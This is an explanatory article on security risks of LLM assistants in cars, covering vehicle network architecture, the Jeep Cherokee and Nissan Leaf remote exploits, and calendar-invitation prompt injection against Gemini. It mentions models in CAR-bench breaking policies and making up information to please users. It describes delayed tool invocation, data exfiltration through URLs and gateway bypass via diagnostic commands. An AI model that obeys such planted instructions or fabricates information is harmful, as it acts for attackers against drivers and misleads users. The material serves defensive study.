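# Security risks of large language models in cars and other cyber-physical systems

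## How a language-model assistant is built into a car

A large language model (LLM) is trained on text, answers requests in ordinary language and can call software functions. Carmakers now build LLMs into the in-car assistant, which answers a driver's spoken questions and operates some of the vehicle's functions. *Agent2Agent Threats in Safety-Critical LLM Assistants* (Stappen, Turan and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at BMW and the Technical University of Munich, lists three examples: BMW's Intelligent Personal Assistant runs on the LLM behind Amazon's Alexa, Volkswagen's IDA on ChatGPT, and Mercedes-Benz's MBUX Virtual Assistant on Google's Gemini. Cars that people already own get the technology too. General Motors announced that it would bring Gemini to about four million cars in the US from model year 2022 onwards, according to S&P Global's *General Motors to update model year 2022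 and newer vehicles in US*.

A car is a cyber-physical system, meaning that its software senses or moves things in the physical world. Its attack surface is every point where an attacker can send it input or change its behaviour. An LLM enlarges that surface because it takes in text from many places, such as messages and web pages, and can turn text into actions. The harm that could follow depends on what the assistant can reach, which depends partly on how the car is wired.

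### The computers inside a car

A modern car contains dozens of electronic control units (ECUs), small computers that each run one or more functions, such as the brakes, the lights or the heater. The infotainment system is a larger computer for navigation, media, phone and voice, and the assistant runs on it or connects through it. Many ECUs exchange messages over shared wiring called the CAN bus. Each message contains a number that indicates its subject and a few bytes of data. The CAN bus was designed without sender authentication, so an ECU will generally act on any well-formed message it receives, whichever computer sent it.

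Most cars have several such networks, connected by a gateway that filters the messages between them. A well-designed gateway allows the infotainment system's requests to raise the cabin temperature but blocks its messages to the brakes.

### From fixed commands to a choice among tools

Cars took spoken commands long before they had LLMs, and many still use the older kind of software. Mazda's manual for the 2026 CX-5 lists the words that trigger each function. For example, the driver can set the fan speed to a number from 1 to 7 or turn the defroster on or off. The software matches the driver's words to one entry in a list (engineers call the entry an "intent"), picks out any number, and runs the code for that entry. If nothing matches, it takes no action. An engineer can test every entry in the list.

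The old design also stops other people's words from affecting the controls. Drivers could ask the earlier Google Assistant for cars to set the temperature, turn on the seat heater or read their messages aloud. A system built on fixed commands sends the text of a message from the phone to the loudspeaker, and the code that picks actions doesn't use it.

An LLM replaces the list of phrases with a list of tools, each with a short description of what it does. According to BMW Group's January 2026 press release, *A Milestone for Human-Vehicle Interaction*, the Alexa+ version of its assistant removes the need for predefined voice commands. In *Your car with Google built-in is about to get smarter*, Google product manager Agnihotri (2026) gives the example of a driver who remarks that it is foggy and freezing in the car. Gemini turns up the heat and switches on the defroster, though the driver named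 neither.

This helps drivers a lot, since hardly anyone memorises a command table, but it makes the engineer's job harder. The set of possible actions is still finite, because the model can only request tools that the carmaker has provided, but nobody can list all the sentences that might lead to each action. Models also make wrong choices when no attacker is involved. Stappen and colleagues reported in February 2026 that even the leading reasoning models succeeded consistently on fewer than half of the tasks with ambiguous requests in CAR-bench, a test of in-car assistants. The models often broke policies or made up information to satisfy the user.

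### What happens after "I'm cold"

Suppose a driver says "I'm cold". Carmakers arrange the details differently, but the request usually takes the following path.

Software in the infotainment system monitors the microphone for a wake phrase such as "Hey Google" and starts recording when it detects one or when someone presses a button on the steering wheel. The recording also includes any other sounds the microphone picks up. Gemini cannot tell the driver from a passenger, according to *Google Gemini*, a help page from the General Motors brand GMC. In Gemini Live, the conversational mode, the microphone session stays open so that nobody has to repeat the wake phrase.

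A speech recogniser turns the recording into text, although some newer models take in the audio directly. The recogniser and the LLM can each run in the car or in a data centre. According to Tesla's support page *Grok*, the company's assistant of that name works only with the Premium Connectivity plan or Wi-Fi, and xAI, which built it, processes the conversations. In GM cars, Gemini keeps a limited set of functions when the connection drops.

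Before the model runs, other software assembles its context, which is all the text the model takes into account for this one answer. The driver's two words are a tiny part of it. The context usually opens with the carmaker's standing instructions and descriptions of the tools, followed by the conversation so far. The software may add the state of the vehicle, such as cabin temperature, battery charge and location, and anything the assistant has stored in memory about this driver, such as a preference for the seat heater over hot air. Gemini can also draw on the owner's manual, Google Maps and the driver's text messages, as Agnihotri describes. If the driver asked for a summary of new text messages a minute earlier, the senders' words may well still be in the conversation when the model processes the request to warm the cabin, even though that request doesn't require them.

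The model then produces its output, which can include a tool call, a request for other software to carry out an action. A tool call consists of a name and some values, such as "set temperature, driver's side, 23 degrees". The model may first call a tool that reports the current cabin temperature. The software then adds the result to the context and runs the model again. Developers call an assistant that works in such a loop an agent. Outside text can also enter the context through this loop, because some tools return a web page or a restaurant's reply.

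Ordinary software receives the call. It may pass the call straight on, or an enforcement layer, which is code outside the LLM, may first check it against fixed rules, such as a ban on opening the boot while the car is moving. The infotainment system then sends a message to the ECU that runs the heater, through the gateway if that ECU is on another network. The message is much the same as one produced by pressing the touchscreen, so the ECU cannot detect whether the request originated with the driver or with text in an email.

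### What the assistants on sale can operate

BMW is introducing the Alexa+ assistant in the iX3 for customers in Germany and the United States from the second half of 2026, and plans to extend it gradually to all models that run its Operating System 9 or X. BMW promises that drivers will be able to operate vehicle functions through natural dialogue. In its navigation example, a driver asks where the world's most famous painting hangs, learns that it is in the Louvre, and says "Take me there!"

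Stappen and colleagues write that assistants already in production can control climate, windows and lighting, and can use outside services for navigation and reservations. Chinese manufacturers' assistants have long controlled key vehicle functions and opened windows, according to TechRadar's *Tesla's Summer Update makes Grok the smart assistant*.

In April 2026, Google began replacing its older Assistant with Gemini in new cars and, through a software update, in existing ones, starting with English-speaking users in the United States. Google advertises on its product page that users can adjust the climate and seats by describing what they want, get directions, play music, and have text messages summarized and answered. In GM vehicles, a passenger in the back can turn on the seat warmer on their side by asking for it. Agnihotri also announced that Gemini would soon have access to Gmail, Calendar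 and Google Home.

Tesla's assistant shows how quickly an LLM can gain new functions in a car that has already left the factory. Grok could not operate the vehicle when it arrived in July 2025, as Tesla told owners on its support page. Navigation came later, and in July 2026 an update let Grok make phone calls, play music, adjust the climate and open the glovebox, according to Electrek's *Tesla's 2026 Summer Update*. Two months later, Tesla introduced Connectors, which links Grok to the driver's inbox, calendar and files (Bailey, 2026, *Grok in your Tesla just got connected to your inbox*). Subscribers to the most expensive Grok plan can also have it order food and prepare work documents through connections to services such as Uber Eats and OpenTable, according to The News International's *Tesla adds Grok AI assistant to cars for hands-free tasks* (2026). A security assessment made in June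 2026 would therefore not have covered either the new things the LLM can operate or the new places from which strangers' text can reach it.

Most of the functions on these lists control things in the cabin. An attacker who opens the glovebox or plays the wrong song causes annoyance, perhaps distraction. Fewer functions affect driving, but it is hard to tell from a menu which ones do. The defroster counts as climate control, but on a cold morning the driver needs it to see the road. "Lighting" can mean a reading lamp or the headlamps. Tesla's older voice-command system, which is separate from Grok, can switch the windscreen wipers on and off, according to the *Voice Commands* page of the owner's manual. The July notes do not list wipers among the functions Grok can control. Some of the older commands, such as Dog Mode, work only when the car is in Park, however the driver phrases the request.

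On a help page, Google advises drivers not to rely on Gemini for critical information or safety-related matters while driving. The same page lists car controls among the things drivers can ask Gemini for.

Navigation is an intermediate case. Normally a driver has to follow the changed route and may notice the change, but there is much less of a check when a driver-assistance system is steering along the route. According to Tesla's manual page *Phone, Calendar, and Web Conferencing*, its cars set a route automatically, without an LLM, if a calendar event has an unambiguous address and starts within two hours of the driver getting in. Outside text can therefore influence the car, but only narrowly, because conventional software extracts the address and ignores the rest. An LLM that reads the same event could in principle respond by using any tool it has.

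Companies disagree about whether an assistant should have any connection to the driving system. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, has put Gemini into its Ojai vehicles, where passengers can ask it to set the air conditioning. The assistant operates "entirely independently" of the software that drives the car, according to Google's *Waymo is bringing Gemini into its custom Ojai vehicles* (2026). By contrast, Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, confirmed in July 2026 that the company was working on spoken control of Full Self-Driving, its driver-assistance system, as reported in IT之家's *特斯拉正开发Grok语音控制FSD功能，未来可像与司机对话般指挥自动驾驶* (2026). A driver could then tell the car to turn left at the next stop sign or to park away from other cars, so the LLM's output would directly affect how the car moves. In June, Elon Musk had given a target of about three months for the feature, but Tesla had published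 no release date by the time of the July report.

### Indirect prompt injection

Messages, invitations and web pages usually come from someone other than the driver. In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker places instructions in such material for an LLM to read and follow. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, distinguish prompt injection from jailbreaking, which usually means getting a model to violate its safety policies. The user is typically the victim of an indirect injection and has done nothing unusual. For example, a driver might ask for a summary of new messages, one of which contains instructions for the assistant.

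The attack works because LLMs lack reliable instruction-data separation, a boundary between what a system must obey and what it only reads. A database has this boundary if the programmer sends the query through one channel and the user's values through another. The database will not then run a value as a query, whatever the value contains. An LLM instead receives the carmaker's instructions, the driver's words and the text of an email as one sequence of tokens (words and pieces of words), and it computes each next token from the whole sequence. Developers mark where each part came from and train models to give priority to the carmaker's and the driver's instructions. This training helps, sometimes a great deal, but it produces only a tendency learned from examples, and an attacker can search for wording that the examples did not cover.

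Drivers sometimes want the assistant to act on what an email says, so training the model to ignore every instruction in an email would make it less useful. Someone who says "take me to the place Jane suggested" is asking the assistant to find a destination in Jane's message and act on it. It takes judgement about meaning and circumstances to distinguish a suggestion the driver wants to follow from one an attacker planted, and a marker that identifies the text as an email is not enough. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang consider filtering for suspicious wording alone fragile, because attackers can change the formatting, characters or language while keeping the meaning.

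An assistant that follows a planted instruction is a confused deputy, a program with legitimate powers that an attacker tricks into using them. The attacker needs no password or access to the car's networks, because the assistant already has both. The harm depends on the assistant's powers. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang point out that the same text can be harmless in an isolated chatbot and dangerous in an agent that is allowed to write to a database. Stappen and colleagues warn that an agent with memory can also store an injected instruction, which can then compromise later conversations after the original trigger is gone. In a car, a false "preference" could return on every drive, long after the driver has deleted the message it came from.

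### Two kinds of separation

Component separation means keeping software parts apart, by network, hardware or permissions, so that a fault or an intruder in one cannot reach another. The gateway provides some of it, and Waymo's independent driving software is a stricter version. Instruction-data separation, by contrast, concerns the text inside a model's context. Engineers may call both "isolation", so when a carmaker truthfully says its assistant is isolated from the brakes, people can easily take this to mean that strangers cannot manipulate the assistant.

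A car can have component separation without an assistant that resists planted instructions, and vice versa. If the separation is flawless but the assistant obeys instructions planted in an email, the attacker cannot touch the brakes but may be able to open the windows in the rain, drain the battery with the heating or change the destination. The gateway correctly lets these messages through because the carmaker gave the assistant those powers. If the assistant never obeys planted instructions but the gateway blocks nothing, an intruder who gets into the infotainment system through an ordinary software flaw can bypass the assistant and send messages to the brakes. In 2015 two researchers reached the brakes of a Jeep Cherokee, which had no LLM, through its infotainment system.

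Each tool a carmaker gives the assistant is a deliberate opening in the separation between the car's components. For Grok or Gemini to run the wipers, for example, a request from the infotainment system has to be able to reach the ECU that controls them. A gateway that checks only where a message came from will then accept an attacker's request as well as the driver's. Unless an enforcement layer checks the tool call first, the only remaining protection is the model's unreliable ability to distinguish the driver's instructions from an attacker's.

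## The 2015 Jeep Cherokee attack and the limits of separating software

In 2015 the security researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek showed that they could reach the steering and brakes of an unmodified Jeep Cherokee over the mobile phone network. The Jeep's infotainment system sat between the outside world and the car's controls, much as an in-car assistant does now.

Researchers at two American universities showed in 2010 that forged CAN messages could stop an engine or interfere with braking. Critics objected that an attacker would have to be inside the car, and could do as much harm there by cutting a cable. The researchers carried out a remote attack in 2011 but did not name the car or publish the details. When Miller and Valasek later sent forged messages to a Ford and a Toyota through a physical connection, Toyota replied that the industry was concerned about wireless attacks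 from outside the car. Valasek and Miller (2015) set out to meet that objection in *Remote Exploitation of an Unaltered Passenger Vehicle*. They had compared the network layouts of many cars, and they chose the 2014 Cherokee because it had a large attack surface, a simple architecture and many driver-assistance features, and because they could afford it.

### From the phone network to the brakes

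The Cherokee had two CAN buses. One connected the engine, transmission, brakes and power steering, and the other mostly served comfort functions such as heated seats and air conditioning. The infotainment system, Uconnect, was connected to both, with no gateway between it and the brakes.

A smaller barrier separated the two processors inside the infotainment system. The main chip ran the navigation, media player and mobile connection, but it could not send arbitrary messages on the CAN bus. A separate microcontroller handled the bus.

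The attack began with the mobile connection. The infotainment system's main chip ran a service that let programs inside the system send each other requests, and the service also accepted requests from Sprint's mobile network. An attacker on that network could therefore run commands on the infotainment system of a Jeep anywhere in the United States, without the driver doing anything.

This access was already enough to change the radio station, adjust the air conditioning and read the car's position. Most of these actions required no further break-in, because they were normal functions that the infotainment system made available to any program.

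To get further, the researchers had to take over the microcontroller. It accepted new software without checking for the manufacturer's signature, so they replaced its software with a modified version that would forward any CAN message they chose. Installing it required a restart, which an attentive driver might have noticed.

From there they could send messages to every ECU on both buses. They operated the door locks and indicators with ordinary messages. For the engine and brakes they used diagnostic messages, which garage equipment sends. One maintenance function left the driver without brakes while it ran. Most ECUs ignore diagnostic messages when the car is moving faster than about 5 to 10 miles per hour, so the attacks on the engine and brakes worked only at low speed.

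Steering was harder because the power steering took commands from the parking assistant, which shut itself off when it received contradictory messages. The researchers could get round this check, but again only at low speed. In the Toyota, by contrast, they had applied the brakes simply by sending forged messages more often than the genuine ones arrived. Most of the limits on an intruder in the Jeep came from such checks in individual ECUs, since the network imposed hardly any.

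CERT Coordination Center's *Fiat Chrysler Automobiles UConnect allows a vehicle to be remotely controlled* (2015) recounts a WIRED report that the researchers had also disabled the transmission remotely, and that the driver had to stop and restart the car to recover. A car that loses drive on a motorway is in danger even if its brakes work.

Miller and Valasek told Fiat Chrysler about the exposed service in October 2014, and in May 2015 that it was reachable over the mobile network. The company released a patch on 16 July. WIRED published its story on 21 July, and three days later Fiat Chrysler recalled 1.4 million vehicles, including Ram, Dodge and Chrysler models with similar infotainment systems. Sprint blocked the route through its network. Fiat Chrysler said it knew of no real attack on any of its vehicles.

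The update closed the services that had been listening for outside connections, but it could not change the cars' wiring, so the infotainment system remained connected to both buses. An attacker who found another way into that system would again have to get past only one microcontroller to reach the brakes.

### What separation consists of now

The CERT Coordination Center, a security institute at Carnegie Mellon University, advised manufacturers to isolate safety-critical systems from infotainment and remote communications, or at least to limit access carefully. In practice carmakers limit access, because complete isolation would disable functions that customers expect. They combine several methods, each with openings that the car needs in order to work.

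Engineers group the ECUs into domains, such as driving and braking, driver assistance, body electronics and infotainment. The gateway between them holds a table of the message numbers that may pass in each direction. If the table is strict, an intruder in the infotainment system cannot imitate the brake controller, because the gateway blocks messages with the brake controller's numbers.

The gateway between a car's networks still has to let many messages through. The stereo uses the car's speed to adjust the volume, and the touchscreen changes driver-assistance settings. Garages need to send diagnostic commands to almost every ECU, and the carmaker needs a route for software updates. A gateway that filters by message number can't distinguish a mechanic's command from an identical one sent by an intruder. The gateway is also a computer, and an attacker may be able to change its software. *Over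 The Air*, a 2018 Black Hat conference presentation, described a remote attack on Tesla cars that compromised the gateway.

A hypervisor is a layer of software that divides one chip among several operating systems. A carmaker can use one to run Android for the infotainment system alongside a simpler system that draws the speedometer. Each gets its own memory and a share of the processor's time. A crash in Android should therefore leave the speedometer working, and malicious code in Android should not be able to read or alter the other system's memory.

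The two systems still have to communicate. For example, the navigation map may appear between the dials, and both systems may use the same graphics processor. Every shared channel needs code to handle incoming data, and errors in that code can let an intruder cross from one system to the other. The chip's low-level software is another weak point. *An AUTOSAR-Aligned Architectural Study of Vulnerabilities in Automotive SoC Software* (2025) traced the causes of 180 known vulnerabilities in software for automotive chips. In 72 of them, the programmer had failed to check a size or length, which can let incoming data overwrite other parts of memory.

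Within one operating system, permissions restrict what each program may do. In Google's Android Automotive, an ordinary app can ask the user for permission to read the car's speed. Only apps that come with the system or carry the manufacturer's signature can get permission to change the climate settings, so a game downloaded from an app store cannot turn off the heating.

An assistant that adjusts the car's climate controls needs permission to do so, or must go through another program that has it. The operating system checks which program is making the request, but not whose words prompted it.

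**Freedom from interference** is a term from ISO 26262, the international standard for the functional safety of road vehicles. It means that a fault in one part of the system cannot spread to another and cause it to violate a safety requirement. The standard assigns hazards a level from A to D according to their seriousness, and many infotainment functions have no safety level. If software of different levels shares a computer, the manufacturer must develop all of it to the strictest level or show that the less critical parts cannot interfere with the more critical ones.

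Engineers check whether a fault in one program, such as a media player, could disturb a safety function. The media player could overwrite the function's memory, use so much processor time that the function runs late, or send it corrupted data or none at all. Memory protection prevents the overwriting, and timers detect programs that have stalled. To let the receiver detect missing or corrupted data, engineers add counters and checksums, which are short values calculated from a message's contents.

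These measures target accidental faults. An attacker who knows how to calculate the checksum can attach a correct one to a forged message. Valasek and Miller did this after working out the Jeep's method from a software update for its parking module. ISO 26262 leaves deliberate attacks mainly to other rules, such as UN Regulation 155. If a manipulated assistant sends a well-formed request to open a window at the expected time, that also isn't interference as ISO 26262 defines it, because every component is working as designed.

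### What central computers change

Many carmakers are replacing dozens of ECUs with a few powerful central computers. Small controllers around the car operate nearby motors and sensors, and Ethernet, the kind of network used in offices, carries much of the traffic between them.

Some of the boundaries between a car's functions have moved from wiring into software. Two functions that used to run on separate computers may now share a chip, where a hypervisor or operating system has to keep them apart. A flaw in that shared layer can expose both. The infotainment system may also be physically much closer to the driver-assistance system than in an older car.

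Central computers also have security advantages. They have the processing power to verify who sent a message, which the CAN bus was not designed to do, and to apply more detailed rules than a table of message numbers allows. The manufacturer can also fix a mistake in a software boundary with an update, whereas Fiat Chrysler could not fix the Jeep's wiring that way. Whether a car is safer as a result depends on how well its manufacturer uses these capabilities.

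The new in-vehicle Ethernet networks accounted for 25% of the vulnerabilities that the security firm PCA tracked in one quarter, more than any other entry point, according to SecurityBrief UK. The share may be high partly because many researchers are now examining these networks.

### The Nissan Leaf: a gateway that let too much through

In 2025, researchers at the security firm PCAutomotive presented an attack on a 2020 Nissan Leaf, which had more barriers than the Jeep. The Leaf had a gateway that filtered CAN messages, and its mobile connection was in a separate unit. Evdokimov and Motspan (2025) describe in *Remote Exploitation of Nissan Leaf* how the team built a test bench from parts bought on eBay and at a Budapest scrapyard, then found a way past each barrier.

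The attack began over Bluetooth, so the attacker first had to be near the car. An error in the code for hands-free phone calls let the researchers run their own commands on the infotainment system. The Bluetooth program ran with full administrator rights, so operating-system permissions did not contain them. They then made their access permanent and controlled the system remotely through the car's internet connection.

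As in the Jeep, a microcontroller stood between the infotainment system's main chip and the CAN bus. This one was better protected, because it checked the signature on new software and its normal interface offered only an approved list of messages. But the researchers exploited a programming error in how it handled requests, which let them send any message they liked. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32058* (2026), an entry in the catalogue of Spain's national cybersecurity institute, rates the error's severity at 9.3 out of 10.

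The gateway should have stopped most of what followed. It blocked many messages from the infotainment side, but it let through a range of message numbers that included diagnostic commands, and these reached the body, chassis and driver-assistance networks. The researchers bought diagnostic equipment and recorded the commands it sent. With these commands they could fold the mirrors, unlock the doors, sound the horn, and operate the wipers and lights. They could also turn the steering wheel, even while the car was moving, according to SecurityWeek's *Nissan Leaf Hacked for Remote Spying, Physical Takeover* (2025). Neither account lists the brakes or accelerator among the functions the researchers controlled.

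Nissan could hardly have blocked diagnostic commands altogether, because mechanics need them. But there was little obvious reason for the infotainment system to send them to the steering. A stricter gateway could have accepted them only from the diagnostic socket, or only with proof that a mechanic was connected. The gateway allowed more than it had to, and finding such mistakes takes a detailed review of every permitted message.

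Repair was also slow. PCAutomotive reported the flaws to Nissan in August 2023, and Nissan confirmed them in January 2024. In September 2024 Bosch, which made the infotainment unit, told the researchers that it had received no information from Nissan about the flaws. Nissan told SecurityWeek that it would not disclose specific countermeasures.

### Malware through the front door

The Jeep and Leaf attacks were demonstrations by researchers, but in June 2026 the security company Kaspersky found criminals distributing malware made for car head units, the computers behind the infotainment screen. Kaspersky's *The invisible passenger in your car* (2026) calls this the first documented case with an infection method specific to these devices.

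The affected units ran software from DoFun, a Chinese company that says it serves more than 30 million vehicle owners. A legitimate DoFun program on each unit checked for updates and installed them, and could also install new apps. The attackers used this program to deliver an app with no visible interface, which then downloaded more code. Dates in the download addresses run from November 2024 to June 2026, which suggests the campaign was well over a year old when Kaspersky discovered it.

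A gateway cannot prevent this kind of infection, because the malware arrives by a route that the manufacturer keeps open. Signing updates helps only if attackers cannot get their own files signed or accepted. Separation could still limit what the malware reaches afterwards, because the malware installed itself like an ordinary app, and such apps have no permission to operate the car on a well-configured unit.

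These attackers apparently had little interest in the cars themselves. They used the head units to generate fraudulent clicks on advertisements and to relay other people's internet traffic, a service they could sell. The likely effects for drivers were a sluggish screen and a slower connection, according to Kaspersky's *Botnet on the road* (2026). But the malware could download and run any code its operators supplied, so they could have changed its purpose without infecting the cars again.

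TechRadar's *Hackers have found a new way into connected cars* reported in August 2026 that DoFun said it had fixed the problem on most affected devices. The number of infected cars was still unclear.

### What vulnerability counts can and cannot show

Individual attacks show how a barrier fails, but not how common such failures are. Several groups have tried to estimate how common they are by counting vulnerabilities, and their results differ widely.

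For *Understanding the Changing Landscape of Automotive Software Vulnerabilities*, Basu and Staron (2025) searched the US National Vulnerability Database for entries related to cars. They found 1,663 from January 2018 to September 2024 and sorted them by the type of software at fault. Just over 1,000 were in chips and other embedded systems. That category peaked at 334 in 2019, when many flaws in Qualcomm chips entered the database, and fell to one in 2024. Vulnerabilities in external applications, such as phone apps and charging software, rose from 64 in 2018 through 2021 to 168 from 2022 to September 2024.

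University of Gothenburg's *Your car’s weakest spot may not be in the car* (2026) describes a later study that compared 413 vulnerabilities from 2022 to 2024 with those of the previous decade. Srijita Basu, one of the researchers, told gHale (2026), in *Cloudy View of Auto’s Weak Spot*, that the share in apps, websites and cloud services had nearly tripled. In Basu and Staron's data, external applications would have gained a larger share even if their numbers had stayed flat, because far fewer chip flaws appeared. The larger share therefore does not by itself mean that the cloud has become more dangerous or that the car's own software has become safer.

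In *Towards Understanding and Characterizing Vulnerabilities in Intelligent Connected Vehicles through Real-World Exploits*, Wang, Ning and colleagues (2026) confirmed 649 vulnerabilities by testing reports on real cars. Most of their data came from eight competitions in China, in which teams attacked 48 vehicles from 19 manufacturers. Cloud platforms accounted for 37.8% of the vulnerabilities and infotainment systems for 32.0%, compared with only about 2% for infotainment in Basu and Staron's database search.

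The difference is probably due largely to how each team collected its data. Competitors with a car in front of them will try the screen, the Bluetooth connection and the app. A database search finds what companies and researchers chose to report, if the description contains words that identify it as automotive. According to the security company VicOne's *Shifting Gears for 2025* (2025), over three quarters of the automotive vulnerabilities published in 2024 were in onboard systems. About two thirds of Basu and Staron's entries for the same year, up to September, were in external applications or in the software manufacturers use to develop and maintain cars.

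These totals count vulnerabilities, not attacks, and a vulnerability may never have been exploited. They also give each flaw equal weight, whether it affects a single app or millions of cars. Severity scores help somewhat, but a flaw's score is a poor guide to what an attacker could achieve by combining it with others, and the Leaf attack needed a chain of flaws.

The Leaf also shows that a count of vulnerabilities can miss the most important one. Evdokimov and Motspan list ten findings, eight of which received new numbers in the public vulnerability system. Those eight include the Bluetooth errors but not the gateway's inadequate filtering, so a survey based on the numbers would omit the flaw that gave access to the steering.

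A flaw can cause harm somewhere other than where it is located. Wang and colleagues recount that in 2024, researchers found a flaw in how Kia checked authorisation that let attackers control cars remotely if they knew the licence plate number. A car executes commands from the carmaker's server even though the server is outside the vehicle. In other cases the harm is a loss of privacy. Data from about 800,000 electric cars in the Volkswagen group, including precise locations, was publicly accessible online for months until ethical hackers reported it in 2024.

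The surveys do support the conclusion that researchers keep finding ways into infotainment systems and the services connected to them. A carmaker should therefore assume that an intruder will sometimes get into them.

### Why an assistant needs a way across

gHale reports that Basu advises manufacturers to keep the systems that control the vehicle strictly separate from infotainment and other connected systems. This is sound advice for the brakes. Few drivers want to brake by voice, so a carmaker can block every message from the assistant to the brake controller without removing a useful feature.

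The advice is harder to apply to the windows, seats or wipers, because the driver can operate them by voice only if the assistant has an authorised path to them. The carmaker has to decide how narrow to make that path. The least restrictive design would let the assistant send any CAN message, as the intruders in the Jeep and the Leaf could. A far better design has an enforcement layer that accepts only specific requests, such as "driver's window, 30% open", and rejects impossible values. Even an attacker with complete control of the assistant could then do only what that layer allows.

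Much of the remaining risk lies within those limits. A request to open a window is legitimate on a warm afternoon but may be an attack when the car is parked in a bad neighbourhood at night. Stricter separation cannot block the attack without also blocking the legitimate request, unless the enforcement layer has information about the circumstances or asks the driver to confirm.

Basu also warned that people can trick AI assistants into revealing information, so it matters what carmakers let them access. It also matters what the assistants can operate. Miller and Valasek needed an exposed network service and a rewritten microcontroller before they could send a message to the Jeep's door locks. If an assistant has permission to unlock the doors, an attacker may only need to get it to read the right text. Researchers later used Google Gemini's permitted tools against its users in a similar way.

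## Calendar invitations that took control of Gemini assistants

Google's Gemini could read people's calendars and operate devices in their homes before it came to cars. In *Invitation Is All You Need!* (2025), Nassi, Cohen and Yair showed that an attacker could open the windows of someone's flat by sending a calendar invitation.

The researchers, from Tel Aviv University, the Technion and the security company SafeBreach, tested Gemini's web and mobile apps and the version of Google Assistant that runs on Gemini. They planted text in calendar invitations, emails and shared documents. An attacker needed a laptop, the victim's email address and less than a day's preparation, but no expertise in machine learning. The researchers attacked only their own accounts and filmed the results.

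The invitation first has to get into the calendar. Users can set Google Calendar to add invitations from everyone, only from known senders, or only after they respond. The known-senders setting would stop a stranger but not a colleague, a spouse or a former friend, all of whom the paper treats as plausible attackers.

### Fourteen attacks in five classes

Nassi and colleagues describe 14 attacks and sort them into five classes.

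| Class | What happens | Attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Short-term context poisoning | Planted text changes the assistant's answers during one conversation | Abusive speech, spam, phishing |
| Long-term memory poisoning | The assistant stores a planted item that affects later conversations | Disinformation |
| Tool misuse | The agent that read the text runs another of its own tools | Deleting or adding calendar events |
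| Automatic agent invocation | A different agent runs one of its tools | Opening windows, switching on a boiler, switching lights |
| Automatic app invocation | The assistant opens another app on the phone | Downloading a file, locating the user, streaming video of the user, leaking meetings, leaking emails, spreading a worm |

The researchers carried out 11 of the 14 demonstrations mentioned in the abstract. The other three are phishing, disinformation and a worm. For phishing, they argue that the link in their spam attack could also lead to a site that collects passwords. For disinformation, they rely on an earlier demonstration by the security researcher Johann Rehberger. They extrapolate the worm, which would email itself to the victim's contacts, from the attack that leaked emails. For the first class of attack, the paper's text describes planted invitations, but its summary table lists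 a shared document as the source.

The attacks on the windows, the boiler and the lights had physical effects, and all three went through the mobile app. A boiler that runs for days in an empty flat costs money, and an open window could let in a burglar. The researchers rated 73% of the threats as high to critical risks, using a method adapted from the car industry.

### From the invitation to the open window

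In Gemini, an orchestrator LLM planned how to meet the user's request and called specialised agents for the calendar, email, home devices and phone functions. To separate these agents, Google let only the orchestrator start them and kept each agent's context private, so that an agent returned only its output.

In the attack on the windows, the researchers sent the victim an invitation with instructions in its title, and it appeared in the victim's calendar. When the victim later asked Gemini about upcoming meetings, the orchestrator started the calendar agent, which fetched the events and returned their titles, including the planted one. The orchestrator's context then contained the attacker's instructions along with the victim's question and the titles of real meetings.

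The window did not open yet, because the planted instructions were to open it only after an ordinary reply later in the conversation, such as a thank-you. When the victim thanked Gemini for reading out the meetings, the orchestrator started the home agent, which used its device-control tool to open the window.

Rehberger had published this technique, called delayed tool invocation, before the study. It got round Google's rule against one agent starting another because the orchestrator, which was allowed to start agents, started the home agent instead of the calendar agent doing so. This happened while the orchestrator was answering a new message from the user. The delay probably also makes the attack harder to recognise, since few people would connect an open window with a meeting they heard about a moment earlier.

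The authors call this a half-click attack. The victim has to ask Gemini about meetings or emails, but many people do that several times a day.

### From the assistant to other apps

On Android phones, Gemini had another agent that could open web pages and apps. The researchers used it to load a page from their own server, which revealed the phone's internet address and therefore its approximate location. They could also use it to start a file download. They stole the titles of six meetings by getting Gemini to put them into a web address, which sent them to the researchers' server when the browser opened it.

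The researchers also used Gemini to open Zoom, and the phone joined the attacker's meeting and streamed video of the user. Gemini didn't need access to the camera because Zoom already had it. The researchers call this lateral movement, a term that normally describes an intruder moving from one computer to another. Here the attacker moved between apps on one phone and gained the use of each app's permissions.

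### What component separation could have stopped

Unlike the Jeep and Leaf attacks, the attacks on Gemini did not corrupt memory, replace software or require a stolen password. The user had connected the windows so that Gemini could open them, the orchestrator had permission to start the home agent, and the home agent had permission to open the windows. Gemini was a confused deputy, meaning that it used permissions granted by Google and the user to act for an attacker who had none.

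The attack arguably crossed a boundary between agents, but it gave the assistant as a whole no new powers. Nassi and colleagues write that an attacker could gain privileges beyond those of the first agent, and a calendar entry should have no influence over a window. But Google's isolation of the agents from each other worked as designed. The calendar agent kept its context private and returned only its output. That output had to include the meeting titles to answer the user's question, and the titles contained the attacker's instructions.

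Component separation would have stopped some of these attacks. An invitation cannot make Gemini open the windows if Gemini has no connection to them. The attacks that opened other apps worked only on Android, because they depended on permissions that the operating system gives the assistant. Google had also withheld some powers from the start. Willison (2024), a programmer who writes about LLMs, quoted Google's notice that its home-control extension could not perform some actions on locks, doors, gates and cameras. A planted instruction to perform one of those actions would have failed regardless of its wording.

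Separation would not have stopped the deletion of calendar events, because the same agent read and deleted them. Putting the two functions in separate programs would not have helped if one LLM could still call both. The abusive speech and the spam needed only the tool that read the calendar, so only an assistant that could not read the calendar would have been safe from them when the attack came through an invitation.

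The user needed the same connection to the windows that the attacker used, and the system lacked a way to separate instructions from data. Even without this separation, an enforcement layer can apply stricter rules once outside text has entered the context, for example by refusing to operate home devices until the user confirms the action.

### Google's response

The researchers reported the attacks to Google on 22 February 2025, and Google asked for 90 days to prepare its defences. In a statement printed in the paper, the company calls the techniques "theoretical", although the researchers had filmed the attacks on its live products. Google nevertheless gave the work high priority, and says it deployed new defences to all users before the paper came out.

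Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025) describes five layers of protection, in addition to training Gemini to resist attacks. Classifiers, which are separate models trained on known attacks, search emails and files for malicious instructions and filter them out. Google also surrounds the material with reminders to Gemini to carry out the user's task and ignore any instructions in the material. Other software removes suspicious links and blocks images from outside addresses. Gemini asks users to confirm certain risky actions, such as deleting an event, and notifies them when a defence has blocked something. Nassi and colleagues write that these measures were either ineffective or not yet in place during their tests.

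In response to the study, Google extended the confirmations to potentially risky operations that control devices or involve more than one app. It then reran the original attacks and many variations, and reported that the defences stopped them.

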